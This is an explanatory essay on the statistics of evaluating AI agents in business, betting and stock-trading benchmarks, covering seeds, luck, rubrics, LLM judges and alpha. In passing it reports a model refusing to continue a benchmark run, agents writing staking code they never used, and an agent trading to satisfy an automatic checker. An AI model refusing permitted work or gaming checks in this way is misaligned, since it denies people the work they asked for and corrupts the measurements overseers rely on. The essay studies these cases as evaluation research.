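By Sakib's formula, when half the variance lies between worlds, no number of runs in one world gives a more precise estimate than two runs in separate worlds. Three runs in three worlds are therefore better than thirty runs in one.

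The scores don't show this, because three runs in one world differ only through the second term, and an error bar calculated from them leaves out the first. If each run used a different seed, the standard error would cover both terms. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, and there is no obvious reason why a run on another seed would cost much more.

Because every model runs in the same world, a boom that adds the same amount to every company's cash cancels out when we compare two models. But it doesn't cancel if it helps one strategy more than another, and the leading models had quite different strategies. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early and had no customers left by the middle of its best run, while Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller base until the final week.

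The same seed may not give every agent the same events. Each subscriber's daily usage is a random draw, so if all the draws came from one sequence, an extra customer would change the later draws, like an extra tool call in Sakib's back office. Another way to avoid this is to give each component of the simulator its own stream of random numbers, such as one for the competitor and one for customers. Extra customers then don't change the competitor's launch dates.

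Even with separate streams, the competitor wouldn't behave the same way towards every agent. In CEO-Bench, it can copy part of the company's recent improvements, typically a random 20% to 50%, so the same draw does more damage to an agent that has invested heavily.

### The intraclass correlation

Tests with many separate questions raise the same choice between variety and repetition. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the formula above with questions in place of worlds. Their example has a budget of 400 attempts and questions whose difficulty varies five times as much as the agent's own results. Trying 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 questions 40 times each. They advise using every available question before repeating any.

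Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance that lies between questions. This is the same ratio as Sakib's luck share, but they treat a high value as good, because it means that an agent gives consistent results on the same question. They gave each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, to two models 64 times. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time, with an ICC of 0.30. GPT-5 with web search was right 44.2% of the time, with an ICC of 0.63. In a business simulation with one seed, a high value would be a problem, because most of the variance would lie between worlds and the test includes only one. The ICC for CEO-Bench is unknown, since calculating it takes at least two worlds.

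Mustahsan and colleagues go too far when they advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves as well. An agent that always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 20% and an ICC of 1, because it is perfectly consistent. If a new version still solves the first group every time and now solves the others half the time, its accuracy rises to 60% but its ICC falls to about 0.17. Anyone following their advice would reject the new version, even though it is better on most questions and worse on none.

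Measuring the ICC itself also takes well over three repeats. In their experiments, the estimate stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks and after at least 32 on complex reasoning.

### A baseline chosen on the test seed

A simple program that never calls a language model has the highest score in the revised results, $15.76 million, ahead of the best runs of all sixteen language models. It sets its prices once and concentrates on one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day improving the product for them and $750 a day advertising to them. Each week it adjusts computing capacity to recent use, and it stops optional spending when cash falls to $100,000.

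This comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. First, the researchers tried 24 versions of the program, combining two price lists, two choices of customer group, three levels of spending and two cash limits. They ran every version on seed 42, the same world they used to test the models, and kept the best, so the program's score is the best of 24 while each model's is the best of three. Second, the program looks up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's table, while the models have to discover it from sales data.

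It's hard to say how much the search inflated the score. If the 24 versions were equally good and their luck independent, the best would score about 1.95 standard deviations above their average. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because all the versions faced the same economy, and changing the cash limit from $100,000 to $300,000 made no difference to the winning version's result. A fairer test would choose the version on one set of seeds and score it on another. The $15.76 million shows that a fixed plan can earn that much in this world, but Claude Fable 5 might well beat the same plan in another.

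### The June results and the revised ones

The ranking changed between versions. The original abstract of *CEO-Bench* names only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as finishing above $1 million. By the time of The Decoder's report, Claude Fable 5 had joined them at the top.

| | Best final cash, June | Best final cash, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
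| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,260 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

In June, these three models beat the rule-based program, but no model does in the revised results, and GPT-5.5 ranks twelfth of sixteen. The one GPT-5.5 run that survived had $6.58 million at one point and lost nearly all of it before day 500.

Claude Fable 5's June score was doubtful from the start. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists only two runs for it, neither of which ended in bankruptcy. The Decoder explains that a third run stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Claude Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore contributed to the $47.15 million result.

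That doesn't account for the fall in the other two models' scores. The rule-based program made the same amount both times, so the simulator's basic economics probably didn't change. But the program ignores market research, social media, promotions and sales to large companies, so the researchers could have changed any of those without affecting its result. They could also have changed the software that connects a model to the simulator, which has a large effect on results. When they ran Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, two programming tools, both models acted less often and earned less.

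Luck could also have played a part. If nothing had changed, each model would have had a roughly even chance of doing worse the second time, so all three would have done worse about one time in eight. The true chance is probably higher, because the three best models in June were the most likely to have been lucky. Results also fell in a 50-day version of the test, where GPT-5.5 made a profit in June but no model did in the revised results. Running the June software and the revised software on the same twenty seeds would show how much of the drop came from the software.

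### Advertising, forecasts and plans

A run produces only one final balance, but the agent makes decisions every week, so the researchers also measured how well the models managed the company during the run.

One measure is the share of advertising money that went to the best channel for each group of customers. Choosing at random would put 20% there. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse. In the simulator, doubling the spending on a channel doubles the new customers expected from it, so an agent that knows the best channel should put all its money there. But the agent has to advertise on the other channels to learn which is best, so a perfect score in the first week would be a lucky guess.

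CEO-Bench also asked each agent every week to predict its cash four weeks ahead, and averaged the errors over the first four weeks. The two Claude models had much smaller errors than the other three. This measure is available early, before a year of luck has accumulated. However, a percentage error can be very large when almost no cash is left, and Grok 4.20 was typically close to bankruptcy when its first forecasts came due. The measure therefore partly identifies companies that were about to fail. An agent that spent almost nothing could also forecast its cash accurately without managing well.

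A third measure counts how often the word "if" appears in an agent's notes, as a sign that it plans for different outcomes. The Claude models used the word more, but this is weak evidence because an agent can write down a plan and never follow it. The June version had a fourth measure, how quickly a model noticed a competitor's move, which the revised paper omits.

These comparisons cover only five models, two from the top of the ranking and three that went bankrupt in every run. A measure unrelated to skill would put the top two above the other three one time in ten.

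The breakdown of development spending is more convincing, because the simulator's rules explain why it matters how the money is divided. Competitors find it harder to copy improvements made for one group of customers than general ones. In each model's best run, Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these targeted improvements, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25% and Grok 4.20 11%. The rule-based program was set to spend about 97% on them.

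The five-model comparison leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice in the same world. Its three runs could show whether these measures reveal anything that final cash doesn't. If it chose channels and forecast its cash equally well in all three, the failures probably came from bad luck or from a risky strategy that these measures don't detect. If its early forecasts were worse in the two failed runs, the bankruptcies might have been predictable months ahead.

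## KellyBench: grading the strategy as well as the bankroll

CEO-Bench's extra measures, such as the error in a cash forecast, each cover one skill. KellyBench, a betting benchmark released in April 2026, records the final bankroll and also grades each run against experts' list of what a good strategy contains. A grade for how an agent decided, whatever the result, is called a process score.

### A football season with £100,000

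Each agent starts with £100,000 and bets on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. (The simulator uses £220, which the researchers rescale.) The agent has match data and odds from earlier seasons and can write programs to predict results. On each matchday it can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. The simulator settles the bets with the real results, releases the new match data and advances to the next matchday. A run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls and costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4.

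Bookmakers build a margin into their odds. In KellyBench the odds on a match imply probabilities that add up to about 105.3%, so a bettor with no special knowledge loses about 5% of each stake on average.

The researchers ran five models five times each. Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankruptcies | Process score |
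|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 12.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest process score of the five models, but it would come second, just behind GPT-5.4, if we ranked them by their best run, as CEO-Bench does. Its other four runs lost 91% on average. In two of its bankrupt runs, it made decisions that were poor regardless of the match results. In one, it placed thirteen bets at once on the second matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll. In the other, it loosened its rules to accept bets with expected losses of up to 10%, according to its own program.

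Gemini's profitable run was the only one of its five that retrained its prediction program as new results came in, so its profit may not have been pure luck. Across all the models, runs that adapted fully during the season lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never adapted. But the adaptive runs included several by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which may have done better for other reasons.

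The losses of the top two models are less certain than they appear in the table. Opus's five runs returned +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, about −19% and −44.7%, with a standard deviation of 24 points and a standard error of 11, so its average loss is about one standard error from zero. If GPT-5.4's results vary as much, it would take about 860 runs of each model to show that the 3.3-point gap between them is real.

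Even 860 runs would cover only one season, and that season was unusual. It had 3.28 goals per match, against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97. An agent that habitually bet against draws would have had the same good luck in all five of its runs. Testers can't generate new Premier League seasons the way CEO-Bench could generate new worlds, but they can use other past seasons.

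Models may also remember results from past seasons, and a remembered score would look exactly like skill in the final bankroll. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0 in the opening match, but still followed its prediction program. KellyBench tells agents to bet only by a systematic method and threatens to ban them if they don't. It reports no sign of cheating, and the agents' poor results support that finding.

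The final bankroll also rewards doing almost nothing, as profit did in the 77-hour trial with real businesses. An agent must bet on every matchday, but it can stake a penny. An agent that did so all season would have kept nearly all its money and finished with more than any model's average. Betting pennies on 60% of matchdays was a good decision for one GPT-5.4 run, which had found that its predictions were no better than the bookmakers'.

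### The Kelly criterion

A bettor with an advantage still has to decide how much to stake. The benchmark is named after John Kelly, who proposed in 1956 that bettors stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises the average logarithm of their wealth after the bet.

Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 55% of the time. Staking a fraction *f* of your wealth multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over a long series, about 55% of the bets win, so the logarithm of typical wealth grows per bet by

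g(f) = 0.55 × ln(1 + f) + 0.45 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate g is largest when 0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.10. Staking 10% of the bankroll makes typical wealth grow by about 0.5% per bet. Staking 20% makes g very slightly negative, so typical wealth stagnates.

Average wealth, by contrast, is multiplied by 0.55 × (1 + f) + 0.45 × (1 − f) = 1 + 0.1f with each bet, which keeps rising as the stake rises. Staking 10% adds 1% a bet, and staking 20% adds 2%. The next table shows the results after 100 such bets, starting from £100,000.

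| Stake | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £146,000 | £165,000 |
| 10% | £165,000 | £270,000 |
| 20% | £99,000 | £724,000 |
| 40% | £1,100 | £5.05 million |

Of these four policies, the one with the highest average final wealth typically loses 99% of its money. Staking everything on every bet would have an even higher average, although the chance of surviving 100 bets is about 1 in 10²⁶. More runs don't change this ranking, because the reckless policy's true average is higher.

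With few runs, the measured average depends heavily on luck. About half of the £724,000 average for 20% stakes comes from the luckiest 3% of runs, those with at least 65 wins. Five independent runs have a 13% chance of including at least one of these. If two agents place the same 100 bets, one staking 20% and the other 10%, the first finishes ahead whenever at least 58 bets win, which happens about 31% of the time.

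Following Kelly's rule means valuing money by its logarithm, which is more cautious than using the square root, as the shop owner did earlier. KellyBench's reward for each matchday is the logarithm of the ratio of the bankroll after the bets to the bankroll before them. Over a season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final wealth to starting wealth. But KellyBench's main table ranks models by average percentage return, and any agent with an advantage can raise its expected return by betting more.

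Averaging the logarithm can also mislead. A single bankruptcy would put GLM-5 level with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the bottom, however their other runs went, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The median avoids this problem. Gemini's median run lost everything, while Opus's lost 13.8%.

### Stakes and mistaken probabilities

For a bet that wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *b* pounds per pound staked, the Kelly stake is

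f = (p × b − (1 − p)) / b

If the result is negative, the right stake is zero. The stake depends on the estimate of *p*, as one of Opus's runs showed on the opening day. The odds on Burnley beating Manchester City were 8.0, so *b* was 7. The agent's program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance, which makes the full Kelly stake 31.5% of the bankroll. The agent staked a quarter of that, £17 of its £220.

Without the bookmaker's margin, the odds implied a chance of about 12% for Burnley, at which the bet loses about 5% of the stake on average. The agent had good reason to distrust its own figure, because Burnley had just been promoted and City were the champions. In other matches involving promoted teams, Opus noticed that its program's estimate was implausible and followed it anyway. The ban on betting by intuition, which the researchers introduced to stop cheating, may have contributed to this.

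Professionals often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because their estimate of *p* may be wrong. If an agent believes that an even-money bet wins 55% of the time and the true figure is 52.5%, staking the full Kelly amount, 10% of the bankroll, produces no typical growth, while staking 5% produces about 0.13% per bet.

GPT-5.4's best run used larger stakes, at 8% of its bankroll. By April it had lost ten bets in a row and was down to about £108 from £220. It then staked £8.64 at odds of 10 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, and the bet returned £86.40. If the bet had lost and later stakes had kept the same proportions, the run would have finished down about 28% instead of up 34%. At those odds, 8% is the full Kelly stake only if the bet has a 17% chance of winning, and the odds implied a chance of less than 10%. Unless the agent had good evidence for 17%, the stake was too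 large.

### The 52-point rubric

To grade strategies separately from results, the researchers consulted people who had worked at quantitative betting funds and wrote 45 criteria worth up to 52 points. They keep most of the criteria private so that developers can't train models to meet them, but they have published four:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Kelly staking | 0 for none, 1 for the full Kelly stake, 2 for a fraction of it |
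| Estimates of team strength that change over time | 0 for none, 1 for a simple running rating, 2 for a full statistical model of changing strength |
| A special approach to newly promoted teams | 0 or 1 |
| A correction for patterns found by chance when testing many ideas | 0 or 1 |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned about 14 of the 52 points on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned fewer than 5. A person with two years' experience of football modelling earned 38 points (73.1%) after having a week to build a strategy. That strategy placed only 39 bets and returned +5.1%. Its own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets, so the profit alone is weak evidence of the strategy's quality.

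Ranking the models by rubric score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by final bankroll, with two neighbouring pairs swapped. A random order would agree that closely about one time in fifteen. KellyBench also compares individual runs. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. The paper's statistical test finds a link that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. But runs by the same model are not independent, and Gemini accounts for three of the six bankruptcies.

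Part of the link also follows from arithmetic, because some criteria concern staking. An agent that knows nothing about football and stakes 2% of its bankroll on each of 200 bets will lose about 18% on average. If it stakes half its bankroll each time, it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Points for sensible staking would therefore predict which agents avoid bankruptcy even if the other criteria were worthless. KellyBench acknowledges that the staking criteria probably strengthen the result.

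Staking is part of decision quality, so it deserves credit. But to find out whether the other criteria matter, a tester should remove the staking points and compare the remaining score with a measure that stakes don't affect. KellyBench already records one such measure, log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the bookmakers' odds, by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Opus, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. Bad predictions were therefore a main cause of the losses. Log loss still depends on the match results, but one large winning bet can't dominate it.

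Graders also have to check the bets an agent placed, because its code alone can make its staking look better than it was. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, then sent a garbled command that put 98% of its bankroll on a single match.

Another objection is that experts tend to reward methods they know, so a rubric of named techniques may give few points to an agent that reaches the same end another way. One GPT-5.4 run had no statistics for the promoted teams, so it let the bookmakers' odds determine its estimates for them. KellyBench calls this an elegant non-solution, but relying on the odds is sensible when you know nothing better. The penny-betting run has the same problem, because an agent that correctly decides not to bet has little use for advanced techniques. Sophistication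 didn't guarantee a good result either. The GPT-5.4 run that KellyBench considers the most strategically sophisticated lost 32.9%, the worst result of that model's five runs.

### Giving the agent the rubric

If the criteria describe good betting, an agent that follows them should do better. KellyBench tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric in three runs. With the rubric, its process score was 55.0%, up from 29.5% in three runs without it, and its average return was −0.7%.

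The higher process score is unsurprising because the agent had the rubric. The higher return is more interesting, but it is weak evidence that the rubric helped. It is 10.5 points above Opus's usual average, but returns have a standard deviation of 24 points per run, so the standard error of that difference is about 18 points. Detecting a true gain of 10.5 points 80% of the time would take about 85 runs with the rubric and 85 without.

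In another test, Opus received a research report and more than 30 academic papers on football prediction and betting. It read the report but not all of the papers. Its process score didn't change, and its bankroll was lower on average. General reading therefore changed what the agent did less than an explicit list did, although this comparison also used only three runs per setup.

The test with the rubric also shows that a developer who had the criteria could quickly raise a model's score without necessarily making it better at betting. Keeping the criteria private delays this but doesn't prevent it if developers can submit many versions of an agent and see their scores. A tester could protect the measure by regularly replacing some criteria and checking that higher scores still correspond to better predictions in seasons not used to write the rubric.

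### Why graders should not see the result

A complete KellyBench log records every winning and losing bet, so graders who read it to the end know whether the agent went bankrupt. They may then give the same strategy a lower score after a bad season than after a good one. The link between low scores and bankruptcy would then be partly due to the graders knowing the result.

Baron and Hershey measured this effect with the pairs of medical decisions described earlier. They placed the two versions of each pair far apart in the list, and half the students worked through the list in reverse order. Students rated the version that turned out well higher in 44.3% of the 140 comparisons, and the version that turned out badly higher in 9.3%. In the rest, they rated the two equally. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably made the effect look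 smaller than it is.

The largest difference came from a decision several steps before the outcome. A physician had to choose between two tests to tell which of two diseases a patient had. The tests were equally good overall, and the students knew how accurate each one was. When the test pointed to the first disease, students rated the choice of test −0.07 on average if the operation that followed succeeded and −1.30 if it failed. A long simulation has many decisions like this, where an early choice of method gets blamed for a loss months later.

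Baron and Hershey ran four more experiments, some with monetary gambles. In these, people also rated the thinking behind a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. When asked, participants said they shouldn't consider outcomes, but they did anyway. Baron and Hershey suggest that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side. After a patient dies, the risk of death seems a stronger argument against the operation, even to someone who knew the risk all along.

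In the larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each person saw only one version of the heart operation, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The average ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64. Telling graders to ignore the final bankroll therefore probably won't be enough to keep it from affecting their grades.

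The simplest remedy is to end the log before the result. A grader can read an agent's prediction program and staking rules as they stood before the first match. For later decisions, the tester can pick matchdays at random and show the grader the log up to when the agent placed its bets. Earlier wins and losses have to stay in, because the agent knew about them and should have learned from them. A grader may still think better of an agent that is ahead, so this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. To measure the remaining bias, the tester could give some graders a copy of the log with different results for the last few bets.

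### Language models as judges

Experts need a long time to read logs of up to 1,000 tool calls, and many testers therefore use language models to grade them. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that traded shares and cryptocurrencies with imaginary money at live prices. Five models each started with $10,000 and made decisions every four hours for 30 days. In one of several setups, agents could search a catalogue of about 300 tools. A language model rated whether the agents chose relevant tools, used them efficiently, gathered enough information and reasoned faithfully from it. These ratings make up 55% of the tool-use score, and automatic checks make up the rest.

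| Model | Tool-use score | Return over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.894 | +5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.864 | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.789 | +7.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.760 | +7.8% |

The two models with the lowest scores made the most money. Zhao and colleagues conclude that returns are a poor guide to how well an agent uses its tools. That is plausible, since each model had only one account for one month in this setup. But the table would look the same if the judge gave high scores for things that matter little for trading.

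Zhao and colleagues also point out that the ranking by tool-use score never changed from day to day, while pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by return. This shows that the score is less noisy, but not that it measures good decisions, since a ranking by the length of the agents' answers might be just as stable.

To check the judge, Zhao and colleagues had a second model grade the same 680 decision logs. Both judges ranked the four trading models in the same order, although the second gave slightly higher scores. They agreed less on individual logs. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings for information gathering were within 0.1 of each other in 95.6% of cases, but their ratings for efficiency were that close in only 69.4%. Efficiency is harder to judge because it depends on whether each extra search was worth making.

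Each log covers one round of decisions, so it normally ends before anyone can know whether the new trades made money. This is close to the remedy of cutting the log before the result. But a log can include the account's earlier profits and losses, which the agent looks up while deciding, and these could influence a judge. In Nakayashiki's experiment, language models drew worse lessons from a run after the better tool had failed by chance. Those models were learning rather than grading, but this is a good reason to test judges for the same weakness.

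Two judges can agree and both be wrong. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) compared model judges with people on work such as turning a design file into a website. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Three model judges graded 92 runs, and their average kappa was 0.46 with a rubric written by a language model and 0.60 with one written by experienced engineers. The engineers' criteria refer to events that a judge can find in the log, such as the agent recording the design's colours and fonts before building any components. But their rubric also had four criteria instead of eight, so the higher agreement may not come only from their expertise.

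Agreement with a human expert was much lower. On single runs, kappa between the expert and the model judges was 0.08 for the finished websites and 0.06 for the process scores. There was only one expert, but their preferences were mostly consistent, with just 4.2% forming a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). When Gupta and Chandwani averaged over all the runs, the expert and the judges both ranked the same agent last of three. The judges put one of the other two slightly ahead, while the expert's preferences showed no significant difference between them.

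In a second set of tasks, making educational videos and presentations, the model judge matched the human preference in only 52.0% of 275 comparisons, even with the better of two rating scales. People and the judge ranked the same agent first overall. People rated the other two equally, but the judge scored one of them clearly higher, probably because the judge gave too much weight to a polished appearance.

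LH-Bench also shows how grading and coaching can get mixed up, because the same document tells the agents how to work and gives the judges their criteria. In a small comparison, the coding agent Codex scored 2.06 out of 5 for process without the document and 2.93 with it. Some of that gain may come simply from following the steps that earn points. Separate evidence suggests that the advice is useful, since only 2 of 7 runs without it, across three agents, produced a website that could go online.

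In LiveMACE's rule-following setup, DeepSeek-V3.2 traded often to keep its cash within the range that an automatic checker rewarded. It scored 0.847 for obeying the rules but 0.623 for explaining how they applied. Under the same rules, an agent loses points if it makes no trade for two or more rounds in a row without giving a good reason. An agent that rightly sees nothing worth buying could therefore lose points, like the penny bettor in KellyBench.

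On this evidence, model judges are useful for comparing averages over dozens of runs if people check a sample of the grades. They are not yet reliable enough for deciding whether a single profitable run was skilful or lucky. In share trading, a tester can compare each trade with a random alternative instead of using a judge.

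## Stock-trading agents: testing each trade against a random alternative

Share prices barely move when someone with $100,000 buys stock in a large company. A tester can therefore look up what any other stock would have earned from the same day, without rerunning anything. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses this method to score individual trades by AI agents.

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of US market history: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators and headlines, then decides what to buy and sell. Its orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

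### Two runs of the same model

Six models made 91 runs in total. When the same model ran over the same period with different seeds, the returns of two runs differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, returned 8.1% and the worst, Llama 3.2 3B, lost 0.6%, a gap of 8.7 points.

The seed in rta-bench-1 only sets the aliases that replace company names in some runs. It is not a world seed, because the market history is the same in every run. When Wang repeated 24 runs with the same seed, the results still changed by 5.4 points on average. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna made 1.5% in 2026 the first time and 16.1% the second. Most of the variation must therefore be agent sampling noise, though small changes to the code between the original runs and the repeats may have added to it.

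If scores follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Three of the six models had only one run each in 2026, and the others had three to six. With this much noise and these run counts, chance alone would put six equally good models roughly 9 points apart from best to worst, about the same as the actual 8.7-point gap.

### Scoring a trade

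Suppose an agent buys shares in a bank, and the shares gain 3% over the next five trading days. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, gains 2% over the same days, so the purchase scores +1%. Selling the shares would have scored −1%, because the agent would have missed that extra gain. Wang also calculates each score over one day and over 20 days.

The +1% may only reflect a general rise in bank stocks that week. If other financial stocks gained 4%, most random choices among them would have done better. Wang therefore replaces the stock in every decision with a random one from the same sector, keeps the day and the direction (buy or sell), and recalculates the run's average score. Wang repeats this 1,000 times and ranks the real run among the random versions. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average.

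This comparison resembles the decision term in the earlier split of a score, with a reference policy that picks a random stock from the same sector. But it uses each stock's actual return, while the decision term uses the return an investor could have expected. Luck that affects the whole market or sector mostly cancels out, but luck specific to one company remains and can only be reduced by averaging over many trades.

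Over 9,101 decisions, the average five-day score was −0.10%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. About half of the decisions had positive scores. The average percentile was 54, which is 1.3 standard errors above 50 if the runs are independent, and fewer if they aren't.

The agents' purchases beat SPY by 0.18% over five days, and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.32%, so Wang concludes that the agents tended to sell too early. But the 56 companies are on the list because they are large today, so their stocks tended to do well in the past. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have beaten SPY by about 0.16% every five days, averaged over the three periods. The purchases therefore did about as well as the average stock on the list, and about half of the apparent loss from selling comes from using SPY as the benchmark.

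*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, uses the average of the 56 stocks instead. It tests 88 combinations of news type, direction and holding period to see whether any kind of news is followed by unusual returns. Fourteen combinations were statistically significant when measured against SPY, but only 4 were when measured against the 56-stock average, about as many as expected by chance.

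Wang also found that all five models that traded regularly in the first study favoured stocks with positive news when buying, but the news score had almost no relation to the next week's returns (rank correlation 0.004). When Wang removed the headlines from two models' inputs, their returns changed by only −0.3 points on average (interval −3.4 to +2.7).

### Trades on the same day

The 9,101 decisions contain much less information than their number suggests, because they fall on only about 144 different days. On each of those days, agents in many runs chose from the same 56 stocks, so one surprise could affect dozens of decisions. If *n* decisions come in groups of *m* per day, and results within a day have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

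n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent decisions. With 63 decisions a day and an assumed correlation of 0.1, that is 9,101 / 7.2, or about 1,260. Adding more runs on the same days could never raise the figure above 144 / 0.1 = 1,440. Only more days of market history would do that.

Wang's confidence intervals allow for this by treating all decisions on one day as a group. The random swaps may not fully allow for it. An agent that buys three similar companies on the same day will often see them rise or fall together, but the random versions break up such groups. This may be why seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while by chance four or five would fall at each end.

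### Choosing the alternative

Beating a random stock can also be too easy. The follow-up study tested a rule that buys every stock just before its quarterly earnings announcement, without judging the company. The rule ranked at the 98th percentile against random stocks from the same sector, but over 598 announcements it earned an average of only 0.18% per announcement after costs, less than one standard error from zero. Wang's explanation for the high rank is that stocks generally tend to rise around earnings announcements, and most of the random substitutes had none coming up.

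It is fairer to compare an agent with a simple rule applied to the same choices. Wang gave agents 409 cases where a stock had fallen by at least 3% on bad news, and asked whether to buy. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash bought in 96% of the cases, and its purchases beat the 56-stock average by 1.10% over 20 days. Buying in all 409 cases would have earned 0.94%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the agent's result is not clear evidence of skill.

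Sales need yet another comparator. An agent in rta-bench-1 can't bet on a stock falling, so it can sell only what it holds, but the random substitute for a sale may be a stock it doesn't own. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021), a study of human fund managers, avoided this problem by comparing each trade with a random choice among the other stocks in the manager's portfolio. It covered 783 portfolios and 4.4 million trades.

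| Days after the trade | Gain from buying, compared with a random holding | Gain from selling, compared with a random holding |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | +0.34% | +0.03% |
| 90 | +0.58% | −0.21% |
| 180 | +0.83% | −0.50% |
| 365 | +1.16% | −0.80% |

The managers were good at buying, but they would have done better by choosing what to sell at random. After a month their sales still looked harmless, so a test with windows of 5 or 20 days would have missed the problem. However, a result measured over a year is about seven times as noisy as one measured over five days, since √(252/5) ≈ 7.1. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues could reduce this noise by averaging over two million sales, while Wang had 9,101 buys and sells combined.

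### Market exposure and alpha

None of these swaps tests how much of its money an agent keeps in stocks, which can matter more than the choice of stock. When the market peaked in February 2020, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks on average. They had cut this to 14% by the market's low in March, and had only 42% in stocks at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Each sale during the crash could still look fine compared with a random sale on the same day.

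To account for exposure to the market, Wang fits this equation to each run's daily returns:

return above the Treasury-bill rate = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise

The market term is SPY's return above that of Treasury bills, which are nearly riskless. The other three are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each β measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with its factor, and an investor could get the same exposure by buying funds. Alpha (α) is the return that these exposures don't explain.

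In 2022 SPY lost 18.6%. All six models lost less on average, but they held only 44% of their money in stocks, so their smaller losses don't by themselves show skill. In the median run, market exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by absolute size. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to +0.1%.

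A single run could hardly have shown anything else. One year of daily returns gives an alpha with a standard error of about 7.2%, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of years. For an agent with a true alpha of 3.6% a year, which would be excellent for a fund manager, the estimate reaches two standard errors when

3.6 = 2 × 7.2 / √years

so it takes 16 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that alpha takes about 31 years. As with CEO-Bench's single world, repeating the same year leaves that year's luck in the result.

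Alpha also reflects market timing, not just stock selection. The equation uses one average market exposure for each run, so an agent that is heavily invested before a crash and lightly invested during the rebound will tend to have a negative alpha, even if it chose its stocks well.

The two GPT-5.6 Luna runs that returned 1.5% and 16.1% show how far the measures can disagree. The higher-returning run had an alpha of +11.1%, which was not significant, and the lower-returning run had an alpha of −4.0%. Yet trades in the lower-returning run beat SPY by an average of 0.22% over five days, while those in the higher-returning run trailed it by 0.09%. This can happen because the trade score gives small and large purchases equal weight and ignores how long the agent held the stock.

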